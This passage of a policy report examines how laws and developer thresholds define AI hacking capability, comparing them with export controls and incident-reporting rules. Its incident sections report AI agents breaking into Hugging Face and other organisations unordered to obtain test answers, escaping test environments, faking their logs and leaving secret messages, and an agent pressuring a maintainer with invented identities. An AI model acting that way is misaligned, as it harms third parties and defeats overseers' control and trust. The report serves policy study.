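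AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It calls the evidence from the networks weaker because it had few networks. On those networks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hacking models even when new. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

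Comparing release dates in this way shows how long open-weight developers took to match earlier closed models. It can't show how long they will take to match Mythos Preview or Astra, and AISI warns against using it to predict that. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but remained far behind the leading US models. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC nevertheless expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027. He was working from a lag of 4 to 6 months, which would put them in early 2027 if it held.

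Adding the lag to the ageing formula gives the time until open-weight models pass a threshold. Suppose a law sets its threshold at an 80% horizon of 8 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task. That horizon is four times AISI's July estimate for the best models, so they would reach it after two doublings, which take 9 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower. Open-weight models would pass it 4 to 7 months later. At the faster rate, that is 13 to 16 months after the threshold was chosen, and at the slower rate it is 20 to 23 months. New York's law had a 12-month wait between signature and taking effect. If this law had the same wait, anyone might be able to download a model above its threshold by the end of its first year of enforcement.

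Price matters as well as availability. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models always solved, and found that Opus 4.5, the older closed model, cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with $1,000 could run such a task 80 times with Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 times with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A capability threshold does not reflect this drop in price, because neither model's ability has changed.

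Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reported similar findings in August from the security-testing company XBOW. XBOW found that cheaper models, including GLM-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, did very well at many hacking tasks. Six months earlier, models of this class tended to get lost on moderately complex work. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that users can afford to run these models for longer because they cost less, and that with more time they sometimes outperform the leading model. XBOW gains from interest in the subject, but AISI's prices support the argument.

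Irregular thinks cost matters more than full autonomy. Its paper *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations have been safe mainly because skilled attackers are rare. A software company with 50 employees seldom faces an expert intruder, because experts have more valuable targets. If a model makes the hardest steps cheap, attackers can afford to target the small company too, even with a person still directing the operation. This could happen without any model crossing a threshold based only on the ability to carry out a whole attack alone.

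Cost still protects some targets, but getting access to the restricted models is probably a greater obstacle for criminal groups. Johnson describes an experiment in which Anthropic's agents found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects when they worked together, compared with 21 when they worked separately. He doubts that many organisations could pay for such research. The larger run used 27 million tokens, while a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's December network used 73 million and cost $168. Prices differ between models, but an expense of that size would deter very few criminal groups.

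### What ages more slowly

A threshold that describes real-world effects goes out of date more slowly than one based on a test score. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to working attacks on "hardened real-world critical systems", and in August 2026 that wording still separated Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. If banks and power companies improve their defences, "hardened" systems become harder to attack, so the threshold rises without an amendment. A fixed simulated network, by contrast, gets easier for models every month. California's figure of $1 billion in damage goes out of date even more slowly, because little except inflation changes its meaning.

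Wording that lets a threshold stay current as defences improve also leaves room for two careful assessors to disagree about whether a model has reached it. Applying the threshold still requires testing the model, and the tests go out of date quickly.

Progress on tests may also overstate progress against defended targets. In AISI's testing, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of its runs on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of them. Irregular compared the same two models on real software and hardware and found a smaller, though still large, gain. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved an elite challenge. A regulator who saw only AISI's result would think that a barrier had fallen and would miss the clear limits that Irregular found.

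Zero Energy was also easier than a well-run network, which affects how long its result stays relevant. Its systems lacked the security updates issued from September 2026 onwards, and the models' only goal was to recover the credential of one administrator account. Mathur reports that in future versions AISI will separate the parts of the network better and start some runs outside it. Those versions may stay unbeaten for longer. AISI says that its time horizons don't show when models will reach any particular threshold, or how their abilities will carry over to real, defended systems.

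All this gives good reason to doubt that a high score today means a defended company is about to be breached, but less reason to expect thresholds to last. Suppose a well-defended network requires a horizon ten times as long as the tests imply. Ten times is 3.3 doublings, so models would reach it 27 months later if the horizon doubles every 8 months, or 16 months later if it doubles every 4.7 months. Even 27 months is well under half the time the EU took from its first proposal to enforcement.

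## How well the definitions fitted the events of 2025 and 2026

A threshold can also fail because real attacks differ from the ones its drafters imagined. Most drafters imagined a person hacking with a model's help. Only one of four sets of events that became public between November 2025 and December 2026 closely matches that description. In two of the others, models broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

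### What happened

The earliest event was the Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. People directed the operation, and a model did most of the tactical work.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that it said matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. KQED reports that the attacker carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI revealed that the attacker was a group of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. The models were trying to get the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was mainly responsible, and that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*,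 call the break-in the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their own.

Other cases soon came out. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Mission Local reported that Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's tests, which shows that outside evaluators can lose control of models too.

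In the last event, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The Paypers notes that the agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a method that quantum computers might use against lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand such computers. The result is theoretical because quantum computers are still years away from use outside research laboratories. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's work, and the NSA mentioned several companies.

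### The events against the definitions

The table applies four definitions to these events. Some answers are hypothetical, because the FRONTIER Act is still a bill and SB 53 took effect only in 2026. SB 53's "catastrophic risk" refers to harm that might happen, so its column shows whether each event was the kind of danger the definition covers and whether it was large enough to qualify.

| Event | EU Code: cyber offence | SB 53: catastrophic risk | FRONTIER bill: critical safety incident | Developer's uplift threshold |
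|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | Probably: a model greatly increased what human attackers could do | Probably not: people directed the attack, and stolen secrets are hard to price | No: the model obeyed its users, and there is no known catastrophic harm | Partly: the uplift was large, but some thresholds require unskilled attackers or destructive attacks |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Doubtful: the model enabled no attacker; the Code's entry on loss of control fits better | Right kind, too small: an attack without human oversight, but with limited damage and no injuries | Probably: loss of control counts even without harm | No: there was no human attacker to help |
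| Other intrusions during evaluations, 2026 | Doubtful, for the same reason | Right kind, too small, on what the companies have disclosed | Probably, if the model exceeded its limits; less clear if a faulty set-up directed it to a real target | No: there was no human attacker to help |
| Cryptographic findings, 2026 | Possibly: a model that finds weaknesses in encryption could enable large attacks | Unclear: any harm may be years away | No: no model escaped and nobody was harmed | Possibly: the findings could help an attacker, but Anthropic's has no practical use yet |

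Even the spying campaign fits some developers' thresholds badly. Anthropic's own threshold covered sophisticated, destructive attacks, but a spy can steal documents without destroying anything. Microsoft's High level is about people of low to medium skill, and a state-sponsored group is probably more skilled than that. Thresholds that describe automation, such as OpenAI's High level, fit better because they don't depend on the attacker's skill.

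California's legislators deserve credit for a 2025 definition that includes both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade control. The Hugging Face break-in matched both descriptions less than a year later. It fell outside the definition because it did too little harm, and legislators could lower the harm threshold without rewriting either clause.

The FRONTIER bill's incident definition avoids that problem, but the U.S. House text does not define "loss of control". A developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it shut down a few days later. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so its good fit is weaker evidence of foresight than California's.

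### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the Hugging Face break-in against the law's four categories of incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and an incident must meet all three of its conditions.

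The definition requires the model to have used deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local later reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that they were deceptive.

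The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not deception, so the break-in arguably meets this condition even though it happened during an evaluation.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because the damage was limited and the break-in was far less severe than an event that kills or injures more than 50 people. The opposite view is also reasonable, because models that can find a zero-day, escape from a closed test environment and break into a company without orders have shown much of the ability that a catastrophic autonomous attack would need.

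California decided not to require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". METR's investigation came out about two weeks later, so he probably did not have its evidence. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill the governor vetoed in 2024, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. OpenAI, which had opposed the vetoed bill, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

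In its defence, the office says SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This concern is fair, because models often exceed their limits. GPT-5.4 alone did so in about 67 of AISI's cyber tests. If each case required a separate report, officials could easily overlook a serious one among dozens of trivial ones. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting companies combine reports and file many of them periodically. They also point out that existing reports require little more than a date and a brief summary, so a low bar for reporting need not create much work.

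A very broad definition creates a different problem. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classifies the break-in as disruption of critical infrastructure. The entry does not represent the OECD's official view. It does recognise the event as an incident, but a site that hosts AI models and datasets is not critical infrastructure in the way a power grid or hospital is. If officials stretch the term that far, they will no longer be able to use it to identify which incidents need an urgent response.

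### Helping an attacker and acting uninstructed

A model may use the same skills to help an attacker as to attack without being told to. A criminal could use a zero-day found by a model, and OpenAI's models got out of their test environment by finding one. A capability threshold can therefore warn of both dangers, but they otherwise need different evidence and precautions.

An uplift study has no one to compare when no person is attacking, and a test of autonomous hacking covers only attacks that the examiner orders. To estimate the chance of an uninstructed attack, evaluators also have to look at what models do when a task is difficult and breaking the rules would help. OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the break-in to its research environment in May, more than two months before it happened, and concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue its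 developer's aims) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company could have found warning signs in the models' conduct that a hacking score would not have shown.

Precautions against misuse, such as filters and customer vetting, would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had switched off the filters for the test and there was no customer to vet. Precautions against uninstructed action have to limit what the model can reach, detect when it exceeds those limits and stop it quickly.

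The two dangers can also arise at different times. A person outside the company can misuse a model only after getting access to it, so duties that begin at release make some sense for misuse. But a model can act uninstructed as soon as its developer gives it tools, which may be months before release. Arnold and Llerena therefore want laws to give governments more information about models that companies use internally. The FRONTIER bill would help by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risk from internal use. California's *SB 53* already requires summaries of such assessments. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must report only when they assess a risk, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, they have a reason to assess less carefully or not at all.

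The cryptographic findings fit neither description, because nobody used a model to attack anyone and no model is known to have exceeded its limits. The danger comes from the result, which people can use without the model that produced it. A developer can restrict access to a model, but it can't withdraw knowledge of a weakness in an encryption method after publishing it. Anthropic shared its work with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it. Sharing findings early gives defenders time to prepare, as it does with software flaws, but a weak encryption method can take far longer to fix because everyone who uses it may have to replace it.

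CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves could also target any code-breaking methods that AI companies discover. A stolen method for breaking widely used encryption could do as much damage as a stolen model. The FRONTIER bill counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, but doesn't mention theft of the model's unpublished findings.

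US definitions are also hard to apply when harm is delayed. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose a government copies a bank's encrypted records in 2026, a model finds a weakness in the encryption in 2028, and the government reads the records in 2032. SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill require the harm to arise from a "single incident" involving the model, but it isn't clear which of the three events that would be.

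### The October 2026 definition

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to National Law Review, the practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. SI stands for super intelligence, the term that an executive order had told federal agencies to use instead of artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov.

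US law defines a cybersecurity incident by what happens to a computer system or its information. An AI system can be the target of such an incident, such as when someone steals its weights. In May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of slides by a NIST scientist (Nelson, 2026), still listed "victim or target" as the role in which an AI system fitted the working definition, though it also gave other possible roles. In an SI control incident, the AI system is the source. The Hugging Face break-in was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI.

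The definition sets no minimum level of harm and applies before release. It also goes beyond hacking, because the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and unauthorised movement of physical machinery. AISI's agent that invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer would probably qualify, even if nobody called its behaviour a cyberattack. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. If staff stopped an agent as it was about to leave its test network, that would be a near-miss.

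"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. This excludes an agent that follows a prompt injection, an instruction an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads. It also excludes a model with a deliberate backdoor, meaning that someone has secretly built the model to misbehave on a signal. The spying campaign is excluded too, because the attackers directed the model. The cryptographic findings would count only if a model had broken its operator's rules to make them.

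The exclusion is useful because the two kinds of incident need different remedies. After a prompt injection, the operator has to find the attacker and close the route they used. If the model acted without instruction, the cause may be in its training, and the agencies warn that retraining could reinforce the bad behaviour or teach the model to hide it better. But a law that covered only control incidents would miss ordinary crimes committed with AI, so it would need a separate rule on assistance to attackers.

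It can be hard to decide whether an action was "uninstructed". OpenAI told its models to do well on a hacking test, and they broke into another company to get the answers. They were following the goal, but nobody had authorised the method. Most people would call the break-in uninstructed, and the definition supports that reading because it covers "implicit" limits as well as explicit ones. The case would be less clear if the operator had told the agent to use any means available.

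Anthropic's intrusions raise a similar question. The agencies list exploiting a weakness caused by human error among their examples, so a badly configured test doesn't by itself excuse the model. But if the operator of a test mistakenly tells a model to attack an address that belongs to a real company, the model has arguably done as it was told. The operator would have made the error, although the company would suffer the same damage.

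Groups of agents complicate this further. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a shared message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. If an agent joined because another agent asked it to, someone could argue that an adversarial source had directed it. The incident as a whole would still count if the first agent had acted on its own, but a rule that assessed each agent separately might not count those that joined on request.

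The word "significant" excludes trivial cases, but the agencies' definition leaves operators to judge what it means. The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If they do, courts may decide what counts as significant.

A victim may also be unable to tell whether an attack fits the definition. In the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's, outsiders could not have known whether the break-in was an SI control incident or an ordinary crime. A mandatory reporting rule would therefore have to let companies first report what they observed and leave investigators to establish who gave the instructions.

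## Earlier attempts to define technology in security law

Lawmakers had trouble defining dangerous technology long before AI models could hack. Export-control officials took more than eight years to turn a definition of hacking software into a working US rule. They raised a limit on computer speed five times in 30 months and later replaced the unit of measurement. The US cyber agency CISA still hasn't finished the definitions that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks left to it. Only some of the causes of these slow or faulty definitions apply to AI.

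### "Intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among states (41 in 2015) on which weapons and dual-use goods to place under export control. Each member applies the shared list through its own laws. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that no member can veto another's exports.

In December 2013 the members added hacking tools to the list, after a series of cases in which oppressive governments used surveillance technology. They defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software also had to extract or change data, or to alter a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside.

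The members controlled products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself. They apparently left it out so that researchers could keep exchanging malware samples. According to Just Security, experts involved in the negotiations said the members wanted to curb trade in systems such as commercial surveillance programs without restricting exploits that researchers use legitimately.

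The Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software also covered a lot of ordinary software. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*, pointed out that changing a program's execution path is a common software engineering technique. Antivirus products and remote-management tools use it, as does Detours, a Microsoft library for patching and monitoring running programs. The definition exempted debuggers and a few other tools, but not these.

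The control on products that "generate" intrusion software also caused a problem for researchers who were developing programs to write exploits automatically, partly to work out which flaws needed fixing first. Under the 2013 text, they needed a licence to send such a program to a colleague abroad, but not to send a finished exploit it had written.

The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls on 20 May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015) would have required companies to get a licence to export the controlled items to any country except Canada. It expressly included penetration-testing products and counted unpublished vulnerability research as technology for developing intrusion software. The department would normally have refused licences for products with zero-day capabilities.

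Under the proposal, an American company that discovered a flaw in a German firm's software would have needed a licence before it could warn the firm properly by sending it unpublished research on how to exploit the flaw.

The department received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said that the controls covered more than intended, burdened legitimate business and could cripple research. The department also published answers to common questions, but Bratus (2015) told the department that the controls were still broad and ambiguous. Guidance can explain how officials intend to apply a rule, but companies must still comply with the rule as written.

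The United States dropped the proposal and renegotiated the wording with the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes the changes the members agreed to in December 2017 and the American rule that followed in October 2021.

| Wording of 2013 | Trouble it caused | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Products for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it | Covered ordinary security products | "Command and control" replaced these words in 2017 |
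| Technology for the "development" of intrusion software | Covered research that people share in order to fix flaws | Exclusion in 2017 for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents |
| Software for the "delivery" of intrusion software | Could cover tools that install updates | Exclusion in 2017 for products limited to basic updates and upgrades |
| Changing the "standard execution path" | Covered techniques common in defensive software | No change to the definition; broad licence exception in 2021 |

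The negotiators therefore kept the definition that researchers had criticised and narrowed the controls around it. Under the 2021 rule, the American company could send its research to the German firm without a licence. The licence exception also lets companies export most cybersecurity products to most countries, unless the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product to compromise a computer system without its owner's permission.

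That condition brought intent back into the rule. The 2013 definition described what software does, regardless of the user's intent, so officials should not have had to judge motives. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, argued that this approach fails for software. The 2021 rule supports his view, because officials still relied on who receives a product and why.

Judging each sale by its facts also has drawbacks. The Commerce Department expected its rule to have minimal impact, but DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception so "highly fact-specific" that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports.

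Bratus and colleagues had proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which they defined roughly as software that transmits data it didn't create, without informed permission from the data's creator or the system's user. This would have suited the original purpose, since a government can't spy on a dissident's computer remotely without getting data out of it. But it would be a poor definition of cyber offence in general, because malware can wipe a hospital's records without transmitting anything.

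The American rule took effect on 7 March 2022, after a seven-week delay (International Trade Insights, 2022) and more than eight years after the Wassenaar members agreed the first text. It took that long mainly because the 2013 definition covered too much from the day the members adopted it, not because of technical progress. The definition described a technique that both attackers and defenders use, and a law on AI models that "find and exploit vulnerabilities" would have the same problem.

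The open consultation exposed the problem before the American rule could do any damage. The Commerce Department didn't have to hold one, because rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt from the usual requirement. It asked for comments because it didn't know what effect the rule would have.

When the department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, its letter named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own employees. Naming products avoids years of argument over wording, but it leaves out equally capable rivals. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised an open letter against the order, said in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws but not uniquely good at it.

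### Limits on computer speed

Export officials avoided this kind of argument over words by using a number to decide which computers to control. In the 1990s the United States rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure officials could calculate from a machine's specification without running it.

The number went out of date quickly, though. From 1996, civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence. Successive presidents announced higher limits for these buyers:

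| Announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Under AISI's two estimates, the length of hacking task that the best AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 to 8 months. A limit meant to keep pace with those models would have to double two to three times as often as the computer limit did.

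Officials raised the limit mainly because ordinary commercial machines kept reaching it. Restricting exports of a computer that many companies sell does little to keep it from a foreign army, and it costs domestic manufacturers sales. But the faster machines were still just as useful for designing weapons. AI regulators will face the same pressure to raise a hacking threshold once many models pass it.

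Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many smaller computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that could do the work of a supercomputer. An attacker could similarly get around an AI threshold by running many copies of a cheap model.

By the early 2000s, raising the MTOPS threshold was no longer enough, because MTOPS didn't distinguish well between specialised supercomputers and machines built from large numbers of ordinary processors. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops (WT). One teraflop is a trillion calculations per second. The new measure counted only high-precision calculations and weighted them by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors.

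Two computers that each performed one teraflop could therefore score 0.9 WT if they had vector processors and 0.3 WT if they did not. The department's 2006 limit of 0.75 WT would have covered only those with vector processors. The weights reflected a judgement about which machines mattered most for national security. Officials could write that judgement into a formula because a processor's design is documented.

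This measure lasted longer than MTOPS. A 2015 Commerce Department proposal in the Federal Register still used a limit of 1.0 WT for exports of some computer software and technology. The compute thresholds in today's AI laws resemble these limits quite closely, since they are also based on counting operations, regardless of what someone will do with the result.

### Limits on encryption keys

Export officials also set numerical limits on encryption, but these limits themselves created a security problem. A key is the secret that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key, the usual limit for easy export from the United States in the early 1990s, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

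The United States restricted longer keys so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. But a key short enough for the agencies to break would eventually be short enough for criminals to break too. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, showed how close that point was by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

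The Wassenaar members nevertheless extended their controls that year to "strong" encryption, which they defined by key length. Ruohonen and Kimppa report that shorter keys stayed outside the controls at the request of the United States and its technology industry. But in 2000 the European Union abolished controls on encryption exports between its members, and the Clinton administration then relaxed its rules for exports to EU countries and some other states.

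Governments gave up most of this limit because no single number could keep messages readable for spies and safe for everyone else. Ruohonen and Kimppa also point to evidence that many weak ciphers were insecure, and to changes in the world economy that made the technology increasingly hard to control. But parts of the old system lasted many years longer. In 2015, American rules still treated mass-market encryption software differently if its key was longer than 64 bits.

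A threshold for AI hacking ability could involve a similar conflict, because a low threshold keeps more tools from attackers but also leaves more defenders with weaker tools.

### Definitions left for later

In March 2022 the US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) but put off the hardest definitions. The act will require certain organisations to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA must decide exactly which organisations and attacks the act covers, and the reporting requirements don't take effect until it finishes its rule.

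Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and 18 months after publication to complete it. CISA published the proposal in April 2024, so the final rule was due by October 2025. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) describes how CISA missed that deadline and set a new target of May 2026. CISA postponed public meetings when its parent department's funding lapsed, then held them in June with more than 1,200 participants. CISA also missed a September target, and sent the final text to the White House for review on 1 October.

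MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the CIRCIA rule was still under review on 11 November and that CISA had not published the final wording. A late-November version of National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. That would be almost five years after Congress enacted the law.

The main dispute has been over how much the rule should cover. CISA estimated that its proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Critics thought this was far too many and warned that the definition of a reportable incident would flood CISA with minor cases (Mondaq, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA had also based its description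 of the sectors on older planning documents, many from 2015. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that those documents were not written to define sectors for regulation.

CISA's proposal defines a reportable incident as an attack that actually jeopardises information or a computer system and is "substantial", for example because it seriously affects safety or significantly disrupts operations. If ransomware locked a hospital's billing computers for an afternoon but doctors carried on treating patients, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the hospital had to report the attack.

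Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, sees a warning here for AI law. She compares CIRCIA with a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, which uses terms such as "critical safety incident" and "severe risk" without settling what they mean. The comparison is fair, but CISA had draft wording within about two years and has spent the time since on objections to its breadth and cost, so a technical definition that everyone accepted might have saved less time than it seems.

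Because of the delay, CIRCIA's reporting duty was not yet in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it was still unclear whether the duty would ever cover a company like Hugging Face. Other reporting duties still applied. Federal civilian agencies, for example, have to report incidents to CISA, and defence contractors have to report theirs to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

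CISA has also improved its definitions without waiting for the rule. On 9 November it released a new version of its incident-reporting form, which uses the standard terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. This makes reports easier to compare, but filling in the form is still voluntary for most organisations, so the change doesn't help with attacks that nobody reports.

The executive order on covered frontier models gave agencies only 60 days to define its central term, but its scheme is voluntary, so officials had far less to negotiate. An agency writing a binding AI rule would probably have an experience closer to CISA's, because companies have much more reason to contest a definition they must obey.

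### Where the comparison with AI fails

Anyone can calculate a computer's MTOPS score from its specification, so if officials in 2001 disagreed about a score, one of them had made an arithmetic mistake. A model's hacking ability can't be calculated this way. Evaluators have to draw it out by testing, and the result depends on their protocol, so two evaluators can get different results even if both do the work correctly.

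Raising a limit is also harder with AI. When President Bush raised the computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS, his officials could keep using the same formula. But once AI models score near the maximum on a hacking test, a regulator has to build a harder test.

Intrusion software was also easier to inspect than an AI model. Under its 2015 proposal, the Commerce Department could ask an exporter for the sections of source code that carried out the controlled function. An AI developer couldn't comply with such a request, because no section of a model's weights contains its hacking ability in a form an official could read. The term "specially designed" helps separate spyware from ordinary programs, but it would not cover a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not explicitly train to hack.

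CIRCIA covers attacks that have already happened. A hospital may not know at first how much an intruder stole, but investigators can look for evidence and correct the first report. Officials who judge an AI model before release have to predict what attackers could do with it, and if they restrict the model, they may never find out whether the prediction was right.

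## Whether rules must wait for definitions, and how definitions can be revised

Fatima Faisal Khan's criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law goes beyond CISA's delay. Khan, of the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, objected in June 2026 that the proposal's main duties rest on measurements and definitions that nobody has produced yet. OpenAI has since argued that governments should pass imperfect rules now and strengthen them as they learn. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because only some duties require a precise definition of hacking ability.

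### The case for definitions first

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed building a federal law on the existing state laws and making CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. Large developers would evaluate their models for "severe risks", publish reports and hire auditors. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would test the most capable models before release. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

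These duties depend on work that nobody has finished. Officials can't compare companies' reports until the companies use the same evaluation methods, and auditors don't yet have common standards to apply. Khan adds that hardly anyone is qualified to audit a frontier developer. She expects these gaps to take years to fill, whereas Congress could override state law as soon as it passed a bill. California's SB 53, which is already in force, might therefore stop applying before the federal replacement worked.

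The blueprint also doesn't define "severe risk", although the term determines what companies must evaluate, which employees the law protects when they raise a warning, and when a company is liable for harm. Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that her company's model can break into hospital networks, and the company fires her. The company could argue in court that the danger wasn't severe, and the judge would have no definition to test that claim against.

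Khan is also concerned about who will write the definitions. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and to use figures that the developers supply. Khan argues that whoever designs the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could enforce the industry's standards. OpenAI would also include academics, security agencies and foreign partners, which should reduce the developers' influence, but the developers would still know the most about their models. Khan accepts that officials need the developers' expertise, but she would have CAISI keep the final say over the content of its methods, publish them and let independent researchers validate them.

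The legal case for definitions starts with fair notice, the principle that a company should be able to tell in advance what a law requires of it. American courts can throw out a penalty if the rule was too vague to give that notice. A developer whose model completes three of ten attacks on a simulated network can't tell from the words "severe risk" whether it may release the model.

Definitions also help officials treat companies equally. If one inspector considers three successes severe and another doesn't, two developers with the same result will face different duties. An agency also has to prove a violation to fine a company, which is hard when the company can produce an expert who honestly reads an undefined term more narrowly.

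Not every law needs to contain a number. Courts have long decided whether doctors and drivers took "reasonable care", which no statute defines exactly. But judges in those cases can draw on earlier decisions and on what competent doctors and drivers normally do. For AI models that can hack, there are few earlier decisions and little established practice.

Khan's argument is weaker for hacking than for recursive self-improvement. She lists both as abilities that lack agreed evaluation methods, but for hacking, evaluators already have exploit tests, simulated networks and a growing set of published results. They disagree mainly about test conditions and what score should matter. Khan also does not want every duty to wait for definitions. She thinks Congress could quickly require companies to publish their safety policies and evaluation reports, and could model whistleblower protection on existing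 statutes.

Writing a definition would at least make legislators decide what they want to prevent. In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Mailyn Fidler and Matt Kristoffersen (2026) caution that in the congressional debate, the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices.

### Starting with imperfect rules

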